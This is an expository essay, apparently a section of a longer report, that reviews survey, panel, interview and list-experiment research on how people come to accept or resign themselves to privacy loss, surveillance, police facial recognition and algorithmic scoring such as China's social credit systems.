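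Dienlin and colleagues count the links between concern and sharing as evidence against the privacy paradox, but warn that they may be too small to refute it completely. A correlation of −0.09 means that differences in concern account for less than 1% of the differences in sharing, so very worried people share almost as much as everyone else. Resignation would produce that pattern, but so would people willingly trading privacy for benefits, and the model includes no measure of cynicism or perceived control that could distinguish the two explanations.

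The panel is more informative about adapted preferences. If people talk themselves into accepting what they already do, those who share more than usual should later worry less or find sharing more sensible. Dienlin and colleagues found links of −0.03 and 0.04, neither distinguishable from zero. That counts against quick adaptation, but the participants were 54 on average and may have got used to sharing long before 2014.

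The model would also miss a change shared by everyone, such as a whole country slowly becoming less worried, because it subtracts each wave's average before analyzing individuals. Average concern did fall slightly over the year, from 3.67 to 3.59, which could reflect adaptation, fading memories of the Snowden leaks or chance. Separating out stable differences between people also does not rule out the influence of outside events. News of a data breach could make someone more worried and more careful in the same month without the worry causing the care.

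A panel on resignation could measure trust and perceived control instead of concern, and check whose trust falls below its usual level in the wave after an update makes an assistant less accurate. Keeping resigned people in such a panel would be difficult. Of the 3,278 Germans who completed the first wave, 2,021 completed the third, and people who think nothing they do makes a difference may well not return a questionnaire.

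### One questionnaire from four designs

Five questions drawn from these designs are enough to tell apart the four users described in the opening section. The answers below are invented and assume that the assistant gets 6 of 60 answers wrong and that the clerk thinks she cannot change her employer's rule.

| Question | Accountant | Student | Claims clerk | Retired man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you want more say over whether and how you use this assistant? | No | No | Yes | Never thought about it |
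| Could you get more say if you tried? | Yes | Yes | No | Don't know |
| How many answers in 60 does it get wrong? | 6 | 1 | 6 | Don't know |
| How do you know? | I checked | It sounds sure | I see the mistakes at work | I don't |
| Would you leave for an equally accurate assistant that you could use or ignore as you liked? | No | No | Yes | No |

The clerk and the accountant give similar answers to the question about wrong answers, since both know the true figure. On the question about leaving, the accountant answers like the student and the retired man, none of whom feels trapped. Only the clerk wants more say, thinks she can't get it and would leave. The accountant is the only one who has an accurate estimate, a good reason for it and no wish to leave.

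People may not answer truthfully, or may not know the truth about themselves. The student might claim to check answers because it sounds responsible, so researchers could show him five answers, two of them wrong, and see whether he catches either error. The clerk might worry that her employer will see her replies. A list experiment would protect her because she would report only how many statements on a list she agrees with. The exit question also needs the follow-up about whether she believes the offer.

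Repeating the questionnaire every six months would help detect adapted preferences. Suppose the clerk says in the first wave that she wants more say, and in the third that she doesn't, though the rule at work is the same and she still thinks she can't change it. If she has come to like the tool, her reasons and her estimate of its errors should have changed too. If they haven't, adaptation is the more likely explanation.

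The questionnaire matters most when usage figures are identical. In an invented example, two towns have 100 adults each, and 70 people in each town use the same assistant.

| | Town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|
| Warranted trust, like the accountant | 40 | 10 |
| Unwarranted trust, like the student | 15 | 15 |
| Resigned, like the clerk | 5 | 35 |
| No opinion, like the retired man | 10 | 10 |
| **Total users** | **70** | **70** |
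| Users left if the assistant gets much worse | 30 | 60 |
| Users left if an equally good, optional alternative appears | 65 | 35 |

The last two rows assume that everyone with warranted trust stops using an assistant that gets much worse, that every resigned user leaves once a real alternative appears, and that nobody else moves. When the assistant deteriorates, Town B keeps twice as many users. A company that watched only its usage figures would conclude that Town B trusted it more, until a competitor arrived and half of Town B left.

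Survey errors would make the towns look more alike than they are. Suppose the questionnaire wrongly classes one in five trusting users as resigned and one in five resigned users as trusting. It would count 15 resigned people in Town A instead of 5, because 11 of the 55 trusting users would be misclassified. In Town B it would count 33 instead of 35. The gap between the towns would appear to be 18 people instead of 30, with most of the error in Town A, where resignation is rare.

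## Surveillance: how acceptance changes over the years

Nobody seems to have given the same people a questionnaire like that over many years. The nearest substitute is a set of interviews about smartphones. In *From Neglect to Resignation*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 31 people in China in 2014 and went back to them in 2017, 2020 and 2023. They asked the same questions each time, about apps, personal information and any steps people took to protect it. By the researchers' count, 20 of the 25 people who took part in all four rounds first accepted data collection, then resisted it, and finally gave up.

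### Ten years with the same smartphone users

In 2014 most participants decided whether to grant a request for data based on the task they were doing. They gave a messaging app access to their photos because they wanted to send some, and they shared their location with a map app because it is little use otherwise. The few who had doubts went ahead anyway. The accountant did not want to give a banking app a verification code, but he could not withdraw money without it. Most participants were not resigned at this stage, and any trust they had was unwarranted. They had seen no evidence of what companies did with the data, and few had thought to ask.

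Over the next six years people began to notice the tracking. Advertisements matched what they had just searched for, and phones showed a light when an app was using the microphone. One man checked his phone's access records and found that apps had repeatedly opened his microphone and photo library while he wasn't using them. A teacher entered her identity and bank details on a website, and someone took out a mortgage in her name.

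Most participants then tried to protect themselves. About two thirds restricted what apps could access, 16 posted less, and 13 tried to confuse the recommendation systems, for example by deleting their search history or reinstalling Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok. These measures took constant effort and only partly worked. A gatekeeper who chose carefully what to click realised that the app also seemed to measure how long she stayed on a page, which she could not control.

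By 2023, participants worried less about what apps collected than about what AI could infer from it. They believed that AI systems combined their voices, locations, chats and browsing into a full picture of them, and that no single setting could prevent this. Many tried new precautions and soon dropped them. One man began typing some of his questions to an assistant instead of speaking, then stopped because "one less voice message really makes no difference."

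A driver who was 27 at the first interview went through all of this:

| Year | What he thought | What he did |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | The phone needs his photos and recordings to work, and this is safe | Nothing |
| 2017 | His feed shows things he has just seen elsewhere, so someone must have taken his data | Looked for ways to prevent it |
| 2020 | Some permissions are risky | Turned off the important ones |
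| 2023 | "It cannot be solved at all" | "Basically" nothing |

He did nothing in 2014 and almost nothing in 2023. A company that looked only at his behaviour in those two years could conclude that he had remained a satisfied customer.

### How later systems change the meaning of earlier consent

Meng and colleagues call the process behind this "cumulative infrastructure exposure". New systems for collecting data are added to old ones, and later something such as a well-aimed advertisement reveals that they are connected. Users then see their earlier choices differently. Someone who shared her contacts in 2014 so that an app could suggest friends may realise years later that she also gave it a record of her relationships, without being asked whether she agreed to that.

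This adds a sequence of steps to Draper and Turow's theory and explains why resignation can take years to develop. Exposure leads to resignation only if people see the systems' power growing faster than their own means of controlling it. So access records and warning lights, which were meant to help users, can make them feel worse if they provide no real control. A privacy law may not be enough either. China's comprehensive law took effect in 2021, between the third and fourth rounds, and most participants still ended up feeling powerless.

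The evidence for the early stages is stronger than the evidence that AI caused the final stage. Three women had reached the final stage by 2020, before the AI boom of late 2022, and one of them said then, "We can never win against technology." A programmer had called the problem unsolvable in 2014. AI may have hastened a resignation that repeated failure was producing anyway. The last interviews took place in 2023, when AI assistants were still new to most people, so the study cannot show whether the feeling lasted.

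The count of 20 is slightly high because it includes two women who were already taking precautions in 2014, so the researchers never observed them in the accepting stage. Without them, 18 of 25 people went through all three stages during the study. Of the five who took other paths, the programmer was resigned almost throughout. One woman, who at first relied on online platforms to find clients, never took an interest in privacy. The other three were still protecting themselves in 2023, which was a burden. One of them, the accountant, repeatedly switched permissions off and on and felt "one step away from breaking down".

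Not everyone in the last stage was clearly resigned, since resignation requires a continuing wish for control. A designer who had turned off every permission he could in 2020 reported three years later that he had "basically stopped worrying about privacy issues". His remark could reflect resignation or an adapted preference, and the interviews included no direct question about how much control people wanted.

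The sample is too small and too unusual to show how common any of this is in China. The researchers recruited through their own social networks and then through participants' referrals (snowball sampling), so some participants probably knew one another and shared opinions. The interviews may also have changed the participants. The team kept in touch between rounds, sent seasonal greetings and told participants how the study was using their earlier answers. Someone who expects questions about privacy every three years may pay more attention to it. Dropouts are less of a worry than usual, because the researchers later reached four of the six who left and found that their attitudes had mostly followed the common path.

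Surveillance is also unusually hard to avoid in China because a few "super apps" combine messaging, payment, transport and identity checks, so giving one up disrupts much of daily life. Meng and colleagues expect people to feel less helpless where they can switch between separate services. They think people in other countries would notice tracking and respond to it in much the same way, but they studied only China.

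### Government monitoring and commercial tracking in the United States

Polls in the United States have reached far more people but collected much less information from each. AP-NORC's *The public is divided on whether sacrificing some rights is needed* (2023) belongs to a series on government monitoring that began in 2011, ten years after the September 11 attacks. YouGov's *Privacy and Government Surveillance* (2026) repeats many questions from the previous year and one from 2017. Morning Consult (2025) has tracked voters' support for facial recognition software since 2019, and the market research company CivicScience (2026) tracks concern about consumer privacy.

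| Share of Americans who | Earlier | Latest | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support listening to calls abroad without a warrant | 49% (2011) | 28% (2023) | Fell |
| Think giving up some rights to fight terrorism is sometimes necessary | 64% (2011) | 48% (2023) | Fell |
| Would give up more privacy for less crime and terrorism | 35% (2017) | 34% (2026) | Held, after 42% in 2025 |
| Support facial recognition software (voters) | 42% (2019) | 48% (2025) | Rose |
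| Are "very concerned" about consumer privacy | 44% (2022) | 51% (2026) | Concern rose |

Support for listening to foreign calls had already dropped by 2021, when the Daily Caller News Foundation (2021) reported the same 28% from that year's AP-NORC poll. Support for monitoring calls inside the country fell too, from 23% to 14%. The Snowden leaks came in 2013, but comparing 2011 with 2021 cannot show whether they caused the fall. By 2023, nearly half of Americans had no opinion of Snowden's actions.

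*Americans warier of US government surveillance* (Tucker and Fingerhut, 2021) reports that more Americans now worry about extremism at home than abroad. That could explain why fewer support monitoring foreign calls, but not why fewer support monitoring domestic ones. Differences by party are more informative. According to an Associated Press report carried by SecurityWeek, the share of Republicans who think giving up rights is sometimes necessary fell from 69% in 2011 to 44% in 2023, when 55% of Democrats still thought so. Democrats held the presidency in both years, so a change in the president's party does not explain the shift. Republicans may have lost trust in the agencies, but none of the published questions would settle this.

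The share of people willing to trade privacy for safety in YouGov's polls rose and then fell. Each poll has a margin of error of about four points, so a difference between two polls has to exceed about six points to be distinguishable from chance. The fall from 42% in the poll by YouGov (2025) to 34% a year later is larger than that. Over the same year, the share who called the collection of Americans' phone and internet data an unnecessary intrusion barely changed, from 56% to 59%. The two questions measure different things. The first asks people to suppose that less privacy would bring less crime, so someone who thinks surveillance is useless can still say yes.

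In 2026, 25% of YouGov's respondents said they had held back a post or message because the government might be monitoring it, and 45% had used none of the listed privacy tools, such as an encrypted messaging app. People in the second group might be unconcerned, unaware of the tools or convinced that the tools would not help. The published questions do not include one that would separate these possibilities, such as whether protecting oneself makes any difference.

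### Police facial recognition

Support for facial recognition, by contrast, has grown in the United States, with Republicans showing some of the largest increases. Many Republicans have therefore become warier of warrantless monitoring but more comfortable with facial recognition, so acceptance of one kind of surveillance is a poor predictor of acceptance of another.

Even this rise depends on the question. In YouGov's June 2026 poll, 43% of Americans supported banning police from using facial recognition and 35% opposed a ban. Support for the software in general and opposition to a police ban need not move together. The Pew Research Center's surveys also asked different questions. In 2019, 56% of Americans trusted police to use the technology responsibly, according to Biometric Update's *Majority of U.S. adults support police facial biometrics use*. Two years later, 46% thought widespread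 police use was a good idea, as ID Tech Wire reported. These figures are not evidence of a ten-point fall, because someone can trust police to use the technology responsibly and still dislike the idea of widespread use.

Pew Research Center's *Public more likely to see facial recognition use by police as good* also reports that in 2021, 57% of Americans expected widespread police use to leave crime rates unchanged. The 46% who liked the idea and the 57% who expected no change need to overlap by only three percentage points, so these figures don't show that many people support a tool they think is useless. A supporter might also expect the cameras to help solve particular crimes without changing the overall rate.

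Two British surveys, from 2019 and 2025, do not establish that support for police facial recognition has risen, because they asked different questions. In 2019, 49% of people supported its use in day-to-day policing if it came with safeguards, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *British public want restrictions on the use of facial recognition technology*. In January 2025, 64% of people in England and Wales supported police use, according to the Home Office's *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025). Wording mattered even within the Home Office survey, where 97% thought it at least sometimes acceptable to compare a picture from a crime scene with police images.

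The best British comparison comes from two surveys that asked about six of the same uses of AI. Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2023) covers more than 4,000 adults questioned in late 2022, and Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) covers 3,513 people questioned in late 2024. For most of the six uses, people saw about as much benefit as before but were more concerned. The number of uses whose perceived benefits outweighed concerns fell from five to three, but police facial recognition was still among them, so acceptance of it more or less held. The share who said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI rose from 62% to 72%, which would be surprising if the public had given up on controlling it.

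The Home Office survey comes closest to showing why people accept the cameras, because it asked how much they trust the police:

| Trust in the police | Support police use of facial recognition |
|---|---|
| Completely | 81% |
| Somewhat | 72% |
| Not very much | 46% |
| Not at all | 30% |

Support seems to depend more on the institution than on how well the technology performs. Only 25% had heard "a lot" or "a fair amount" about police use of facial recognition, and 32% named greater accuracy or reliability than officers as a benefit. NatCen (2025) found that people with authoritarian views are more positive about police facial recognition than people with libertarian views. Trusting the cameras because one trusts the police can still be warranted, but only if people would find out when the police used them badly.

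The 30% of complete distrusters who supported the technology are harder to explain. They might prefer a machine to an officer's judgment, or think the cameras are coming whatever they say. Another 31% of complete distrusters neither supported nor opposed it, or weren't sure. The published findings do not include a question about whether objecting would achieve anything, so resigned people could be in either group.

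### People the averages miss

High average acceptance can hide a sizeable minority who object. *Digital doubters in different political and cultural contexts* (Kostka, 2023) looked for them in online surveys about facial recognition in 2019, Covid contact-tracing apps in 2020, and China's social credit systems. Its "digital doubters" include people who oppose a technology and people who say they neither accept nor oppose it.

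| | Oppose | Oppose or neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition, China | 9% | 34% |
| Facial recognition, Germany | 32% | 63% |
| Contact-tracing apps, China | 2% | 19% |
| Contact-tracing apps, Germany | 27% | 60% |

Kostka counted neutral answers along with open opposition because people in China may give neutral answers to hide their doubts, for fear of the state. Social scientists call this preference falsification. In China, 9% of people openly opposed facial recognition, but the share with doubts may be nearer a third, or higher if some people who claimed to accept it were also being careful. In Germany, the combined figure of 63% probably overstates doubt, because Germans have little to fear from a survey about cameras and many of their neutral answers are probably sincere. About a quarter of people in the United States and Britain openly opposed facial recognition.

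People who opposed these technologies tended not to believe that facial recognition improved security or that a contact-tracing app made it safer to go out. People who distrusted the government also tended to have doubts. Kostka's respondents were internet users who answered for small rewards, so the sample probably left out some of the strongest sceptics.

The figures on contact-tracing apps come from one year, so they cannot show whether acceptance rose or fell, and no long series on these apps seems to exist. They still raise the puzzle of why a compulsory app met less opposition than a voluntary one. China's Health Code app was compulsory in practice because it decided who could enter a shopping centre, yet only 2% opposed it. Germany's app was voluntary and its designers had made many changes to protect privacy, but 27% opposed it. Fear of the authorities, trust in the government and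 a belief that the app saved lives could each help explain the low Chinese figure. People might also have persuaded themselves to like an app they could not refuse.

National averages also hide differences between groups. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's 2024 survey, 39% of the British public were concerned about police facial recognition, compared with 57% of Black people and 52% of Asian people. Black and Asian people were also more likely to worry about false accusations. The institute surveyed extra people from these groups so that their answers could be examined separately. The Home Office found that Black respondents were both more likely to know a good deal about police use of the technology and more likely to oppose it, so for them, at least, knowing more does not seem to have been reassuring.

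### Three reasons acceptance might grow after a system arrives

Governments and companies sometimes expect opposition to fade once a technology is in place. People may learn from experience that it works, in which case their growing trust is warranted. They may rationalise it, starting to see its good side because they are stuck with it. Or they may stop objecting but dislike it as much as before.

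Kristin Laurin, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, studied rationalisation in three real cases in *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018). In San Francisco, she used Facebook advertisements to recruit people for a survey about a ban on selling plastic water bottles. People who answered on the Tuesday after the ban took effect liked it more than those who answered on the Tuesday before (Association for Psychological Science, *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*, 2018). In Ontario, she asked smokers how much of their smoking they did in parks and on restaurant patios, shortly before a law banned smoking there. Those asked again after the law took effect gave lower figures than they had at first, as if they had given up less. Those asked again just before it took effect did not change their figures.

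Laurin also surveyed Americans twice before Donald Trump's inauguration in 2017 and once in the three days after it. Their attitudes to his presidency improved once he took office, even among people who had wanted another candidate or thought he performed badly at the ceremony. These changes happened too fast for people to have learned much about how well a law or a president was working. The bottle study is the weakest of the three because it compared different people before and after, and the two groups may have differed for other reasons.

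People rationalise a restriction most readily when they see no way to avoid it. In the experiments in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, participants who learned that a restriction was certain to take effect came to view it more favourably and cared less about the freedom they were losing. When the restriction was not certain, participants reacted the opposite way. The response also depends on the subject. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* reports that support for abortion rights grew in the year after the US Supreme Court's ruling in *Roe v. Wade*, while the court's decision on same-sex marriage changed attitudes less.

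These explanations make different predictions about surveillance:

| | Approval of the system | Wish for control | If people learn of serious errors | If people can easily refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People learn that it works | Rises gradually, as evidence arrives | May fade | Approval falls | Most stay |
| People rationalise | Rises within days, even without experience of it | Fades | Approval falls little while the system seems inevitable | Approval falls back |
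| People give up | Stays low, though protest fades | Remains | Little changes | Many leave |

The Chinese interviews fit the last row best. Participants disliked tracking more as they learned more about it. Most stopped acting on that dislike, though they did not come to approve of tracking. The designer who had stopped worrying may have rationalised a little, but he was not typical.

In American polls, approval of government monitoring fell as the monitoring continued for years, which fits neither learning nor rationalisation. Rationalisation may have raised approval just after 2001, but a poll series that began in 2011 might not show it. Americans also had reason to think the monitoring could end, because the law behind much of it, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, expires unless Congress renews it. *Reactance Versus Rationalization* implies that this should make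 people resist.

American support for facial recognition is the only measure in these series that clearly rose, and any of the three explanations might account for part of the increase. Voters may have learned from unlocking their phones that the technology works. They may have come to see the cameras as inevitable and begun to like them. Some may have stopped opposing the software because opposition seemed pointless, although people who had given up would be more likely to choose a neutral answer than to express support. A poll that measures only support cannot distinguish these groups.

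Researchers could do better by studying the gradual spread of live facial recognition in England and Wales, where some police forces scan passers-by with cameras on vans and others do not. They could survey the same people a month before the vans arrive in their area, a week after, and again a year later, alongside people in areas without vans. A jump in approval after one week, especially among people who had never seen a van, would suggest rationalisation. If approval rose only later, and only among people who knew that the cameras made few mistakes, learning would be the better explanation. The survey would also need the two questions about control, to identify people who had given up.

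## Algorithmic scoring: approval that depends on what people know

Even with both questions about control, a survey would misread two groups of people. The first group approves of a system only because they have not heard something that would change their minds. They are not resigned, since they have no complaint, but their trust is not warranted either, since they have little evidence for it. The second group opposes the system but tells the interviewer that they approve. They may or may not be resigned, but the survey will count them as supporters either way.

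Algorithmic scoring makes both errors likely. An applicant may never learn that a lender or welfare office has scored her, whereas a street camera is visible to anyone walking past. If the government keeps the score, she may also think it unwise to criticise the scoring to a survey interviewer.

Researchers can find these people by telling respondents something damaging about the system, or by asking for their opinion in a way that hides each person's answer. The table shows how each group should react.

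| | Learns of a serious abuse | Can answer without anyone knowing |
|---|---|---|
| Warranted trust | Approves less | Still approves |
| Uninformed approval | Approves less | Still approves |
| Resignation | Changes little, having expected it | Still wants control |
| Hidden opposition | May go on claiming to approve | Admits to opposing it |

The first two rows are identical because a person with good reasons for her trust would also think worse of a system that turned out to be abusive. The difference is whether she would have heard of the abuse without a researcher telling her.

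### China's many social credit systems

Most of the research on both problems concerns China's social credit systems. In 2014 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan for a national system to rate the trustworthiness of people, companies and public bodies. The national system had not taken shape years later. By 2018, 43 city governments were running pilots with different rules, according to SCCEI's *Information Control and Public Support for China's Social Credit System*, a research summary from a centre at Stanford University. Most pilots pooled records and did not watch people in real time. Cities put people on "redlists" for rewards or "blacklists" for penalties, which ranged from public shaming to restrictions on train travel, loans and government jobs. At least ten local governments also had rules for punishing petitioners and protesters.

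Companies also ran their own scoring systems. Good Authority's *What do people in China think about 'social credit' monitoring* (2019) compares the best known, Zhima or Sesame Credit, to a voluntary loyalty scheme. A high score brings cheaper loans and easier bicycle hire. People who say they approve of "social credit" may therefore be thinking of a shopping perk or a government blacklist.

Early approval of China's social credit systems was very high. *China's Social Credit Systems and Public Opinion* (Kostka, 2019) drew on a survey of 2,209 internet users in early 2018. Kostka's article for the German think tank MERICS, *China's social credit systems are highly popular*, reports that 80% approved, 19% neither approved nor disapproved, and 1% disapproved. Few respondents can have judged the government pilots from experience, since more than 80% used a commercial system but only 7% knew they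 belonged to a government one. Of the 43% who lived in a place with a government pilot, 11% knew they were in it.

Richer, better-educated, urban and older people approved most. Kostka's explanation is that they get more of the benefits and see the systems as a remedy for fraud and unsafe food. In the survey, 76% said a lack of trust was a problem in Chinese society. A later survey of 1,173 city residents, described in SCCEI's *Who Supports Social Credit Systems in China*, also found more support among the well-off. But people who had used commercial systems such as Zhima tended to be less supportive of state-run ones, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that benefits increase approval.

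Some of Kostka's interviewees assumed the security services could already see their data, so they were not worried about the systems as tools of social control. Any who also wanted to keep the data private were resigned, and the survey could have counted them as supporters of the systems.

### Telling people what the system can do

In an information experiment, researchers randomly divide people into groups, give each group different facts and then ask everyone the same question. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so any difference in their answers must come from the facts or from chance.

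Xu, Kostka and Cao (2022), in *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China*, surveyed 750 students in 2019 at three universities in the east, north and west of the country. One group read about the social credit system's role in keeping order, for example by punishing a drunk driver who had caused an accident. Another read about its use for repression, for example to punish a citizen who had criticised the government. A third group read about both, and a fourth about neither. Support averaged 7.5 out of 10. Reading about repression lowered it by 12% (roughly 0.9 of a point), while reading about public order did not raise it.

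The students had probably already heard positive news about social credit. Of 646 reports on the system from three leading state media outlets, 2.8% (about 18) were negative, and only one of those contained a sentence about possible political repression. The fall in support was also larger among students who got their information only from state media. In a separate national survey of 2,028 internet users, people who had learned of the system through state media supported it more. This is weaker evidence, because people who like the government may also prefer its news.

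Even after falling by 0.9, average support was about 6.6, above the middle of the scale. Some of the remaining supporters may not have minded. In the survey of city residents, 49% supported recording protests and petitions in people's social credit files.

A smaller study found a larger change. Rieger, Wang and Ohlberg (2020), in *What do young Chinese think about social credit*, asked students in China, Taiwan and Germany about four policies modelled on real pilots. One was a single score, based on everything from paying bills to sorting rubbish, that decides privileges such as booking high-speed trains. Support for it among the Chinese students fell from 53% to 29% after they read about possible benefits and dangers. The Taiwanese students did not change their minds, and the German students became slightly more positive.

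The study had no control group, but being asked twice probably doesn't explain the fall in the Chinese students' approval, because the Germans and Taiwanese also answered twice and their approval did not fall. A better explanation is that each group reacted to whatever was new to it. Of the Chinese students, 30% had never come across these measures in the media, against 15% of the Germans, and the coverage the Chinese had seen was more favourable. The drop from 53% to 29% looks bigger than the 12% fall in the other experiment partly because it measures the share of students who approve. If many students are only just in favour, a small loss of enthusiasm moves a lot of them to "neutral".

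The effect of criticism depends on what the system monitors. Xu, Krueger and colleagues (2025), in *Media framing and public support for China's social credit system*, showed some of their 1,600 Chinese participants how Western media describe the system. This lowered support among those who had read that the system monitors social behaviour, but made no difference among those who had read that it monitors financial behaviour. Criticism may therefore weaken people's approval of a score for general conduct more easily than their approval of a score for unpaid debts.

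*When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance* (Chen and Zhan, 2025) extended the method to other kinds of monitoring in two experiments with 2,133 people in all. Everyone read that cameras and phone tracking help to fight crime and disease. Some also read that the state uses them to collect data on citizens and to suppress dissent. Participants then rated four monitoring measures from 1 (strongly oppose) to 4 (strongly support).

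| Measure | Average support | Fall after reading about both uses |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras in public places | 3.35 | 0.12 |
| Cameras in housing complexes | 3.30 | 0.14 |
| Tracking the location of phones | 2.7 | 0.27 |
| Analysing messages, searches and purchases | 2.2 | 0.22 |

The damaging facts in this experiment came from China's state media, which had reported, for example, that officials used Covid health codes to stop people withdrawing money from their banks. So the information was public, but many participants either had not seen it or had not connected it with the cameras on their street.

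### Opposition that people hide

Fear could distort all these results. Reading that the state punishes critics gives participants a reason to dislike the system and a reason not to say so. Support may therefore have fallen more than the results show.

In *Knowing Is Disturbing*, Guo and Kostka looked for signs of this in a 2023 experiment with 4,507 people in China. Participants read about a fictional Xiao Zhang, who in some versions finds out that the authorities are recording his payments, journeys and chats, or that his posts keep disappearing. They then rated the state's digital practices twice, first as if they were Xiao Zhang and then as themselves. Reading about the monitoring made their ratings as Xiao Zhang much more negative, but mostly had no statistically significant effect on their ratings as themselves.

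Guo and Kostka suggest that people may censor themselves when the question is about the real government, or may rationalise what they have to live with. A simpler possibility is that readers learn little about their own situation from a story about Xiao Zhang. Someone can feel sorry for him and still believe that nobody reads her own messages. This fits one of the researchers' 50 interviews, in which the interviewee said that "only criminals will mind" surveillance and that ordinary people had no reason to worry.

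Researchers can measure hidden opposition more directly with a list experiment, which lets people express an opinion without revealing that they hold it. In an invented example, 500 people see a list of four things, such as longer school holidays and smoking in restaurants, and say how many they support, but not which. Another 500 people see the same list with "the social credit system" added. The first group supports 2.1 items on average and the second 2.7. Because the lists were assigned at random, the extra 0.6 must come from the added item, so about 60% of people support the system. If 80% say they support it when asked directly, about 20% of people are claiming support they do not feel.

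This protection makes the estimate less precise. If people's counts typically differ from the average by about 0.8, the margin of error on that 60% is about ten points, compared with about two and a half for a direct question to the same 1,000 people. The disguise also fails for anyone who supports everything or nothing on the list, because "five" or "none" reveals their answer. And someone who thinks the state reads all online surveys may not trust the disguise.

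Nicholson and Huang (2022), in *Making the List*, used a list experiment to study trust in the Chinese government. In 2018 they asked 1,602 internet users how many of the groups on a list they trusted. The list contained neighbours, schoolmates or colleagues, drug users and the police, and for some people it also included the central government. Asked directly, 90.4% said they trusted the central government. The estimate from the list experiment was 76.7%, which is 13.7 points lower. For local government the gap was 5.3 points.

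Other researchers have found gaps of 4 points (Tang), 25 points (Robinson and Tannenberg) and 28 points (Li, Shi and Zhu) for the central government or national leaders. None of these studies asked about social credit, but the last column of the table shows what Kostka's 80% approval would be if people had exaggerated it by the same amounts.

| Study | How people took part | Gap in points | 80% would become |
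|---|---|---|---|
| Tang | Face to face, national sample | 4 | 76% |
| Nicholson and Huang | Online | 13.7 | 66% |
| Robinson and Tannenberg | Online | 25 | 55% |
| Li, Shi and Zhu | Online | 28 | 52% |

Differences in who took part probably explain some of the disagreement. Online samples in China are younger and better educated than the population, and the two studies with the largest gaps did not adjust for this. Timing may also matter, since Tang's interviews date from 2012–13 and Nicholson and Huang suspect that the question had become more sensitive by 2018. The margins of error are wide enough that chance could also account for part of the difference.

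By any of these figures, a majority would still have approved of social credit in 2018. But the size of the exaggeration depends on the topic, so the table is only a rough guide. When Nicholson and Huang asked about removing the limit on the president's terms in office, the gap was 22.6 points, much larger than for trust in the government. Chen and Zhan's participants gave phone monitoring low ratings, which shows that many people in China will openly oppose something the state does.

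Neutral answers can also hide opposition. Of the people who told Nicholson and Huang that they neither supported nor opposed removing the term limit, only about 44% supported it in the list experiment. If the 19% who were neutral in Kostka's study were similar, about half of them were quiet opponents, and the 1% who openly disapproved would be a large undercount of the opposition.

In the list experiments, people with high incomes exaggerated their trust in the government and people with low incomes did not, perhaps because the rich have more to lose. Caution could therefore explain part of why wealthy city-dwellers approve most of social credit. Lü and Yang, who studied this kind of bias in Chinese surveys, warn that researchers can rarely tell in advance whether it makes a correlation look too strong or too weak. Kostka was reassured by interviews that matched her survey, but people who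 are careful with an anonymous questionnaire are likely to be at least as careful with an interviewer.

### Credit, welfare and hiring scores elsewhere

Almost nobody has repeated the same survey questions about scoring over time. The British survey in which concern about AI rose between late 2022 and late 2024 seems to be the only repeated national survey that covers scoring. The Ada Lovelace Institute and its partner asked in both rounds about AI that assesses eligibility for welfare benefits and AI that predicts whether a borrower will repay a loan. There seems to be no comparable series on welfare-fraud scoring, automated hiring or ordinary credit scores, which lenders have used for decades. The Rutgers figures on hiring, loans and parole cover only the summer of 2026, so they cannot show a trend.

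Even the British series offers little evidence of how people adjust to being scored, because most respondents did not know about it. In the second round, according to NatCen, 93% of adults had heard of driverless cars and 90% had heard of police facial recognition. Only 24% had heard of AI that decides who is eligible for a loan, and 18% had heard of AI in welfare assessments. The 82% who had not heard of welfare AI were giving a first impression of something they had just read about. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that these technologies are already in use but are less visible in public discussion.

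The British are therefore like the Chinese city-dwellers who did not know they were in a pilot. A rise in concern about welfare scoring between two surveys may reflect a change of mood about AI in general, since few people can have learned anything about the scoring itself. A more useful survey would follow people who apply for loans or benefits, tell them that a computer scored them, and ask their opinion before and after the decision.

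### Whether disclosure would expose unwarranted trust in democracies

When approval falls after a fact is disclosed, some of that approval must have depended on people not knowing the fact or not thinking about it. The fall also shows that not all of these people were resigned. As Karpa and Rochlitz (2024) explain in *Authoritarian Surveillance and Public Support for Digital Governance Solutions*, if citizens had long taken state surveillance for granted, a reminder of it would not change their answers.

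The earlier approval may still have been reasonable, because almost anything loses support when people hear only the worst about it. A researcher could lower approval of hospitals by describing a surgeon's worst mistake. A fair test needs facts that are true and typical. Xu, Kostka and Cao's example of repression was true of some local systems, but a student whose city had no such rule might reasonably have kept supporting that city's system. Rieger and colleagues described benefits as well as dangers, so their result is less open to this objection. None of these experiments followed people for months, so approval may have recovered once participants went back to their usual news.

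Karpa and Rochlitz tried the test in five countries in 2022. Participants considered a government database that would make public services more efficient and help prosecute people who "violate law and order". In one version, someone who joined an unauthorised protest could lose access to public transport. In Russia, where the researchers interviewed 2,462 people by telephone, that version cut approval from 70.1% to 45.9%. Approval also fell in Turkey, Estonia and Germany, so the effect is not limited to authoritarian states. In the United States it fell from 45.9% to about 41%, which could be chance. Karpa reports in *We Asked Americans About Government Surveillance in 2022. Now It's Happening* that 33% of Americans under 30 approved of the protest version, compared with 51% of those over 60.

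The results in Kazakhstan were different again. *Algorithmic Governance Solutions, Institutional Gaps and Political Control in Central Asia* (Karpa and Rochlitz) describes a March 2025 survey of 3,124 people there. Of these, 78.1% approved of such systems, and mentioning political control reduced support by only 5.9%. Kazakhs may care less about this use, or may have expected it. They may also have been afraid to object, since *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (Karpa 2026) found in another experiment there that people who feel watched are less willing to express political views.

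These results show that people in democracies dislike political misuse, but not that they trust existing systems without good reason. The database was imaginary, and the two versions described different systems, so a German could approve of the vague one and reject the one that punishes protesters without having been mistaken. To expose unwarranted trust, researchers have to tell people something they didn't know about a system they already live with. Karpa and Rochlitz cite one such case, a 2022 study by Peng, in which Americans of all political views became less supportive of facial recognition after learning that it may be biased against some groups.

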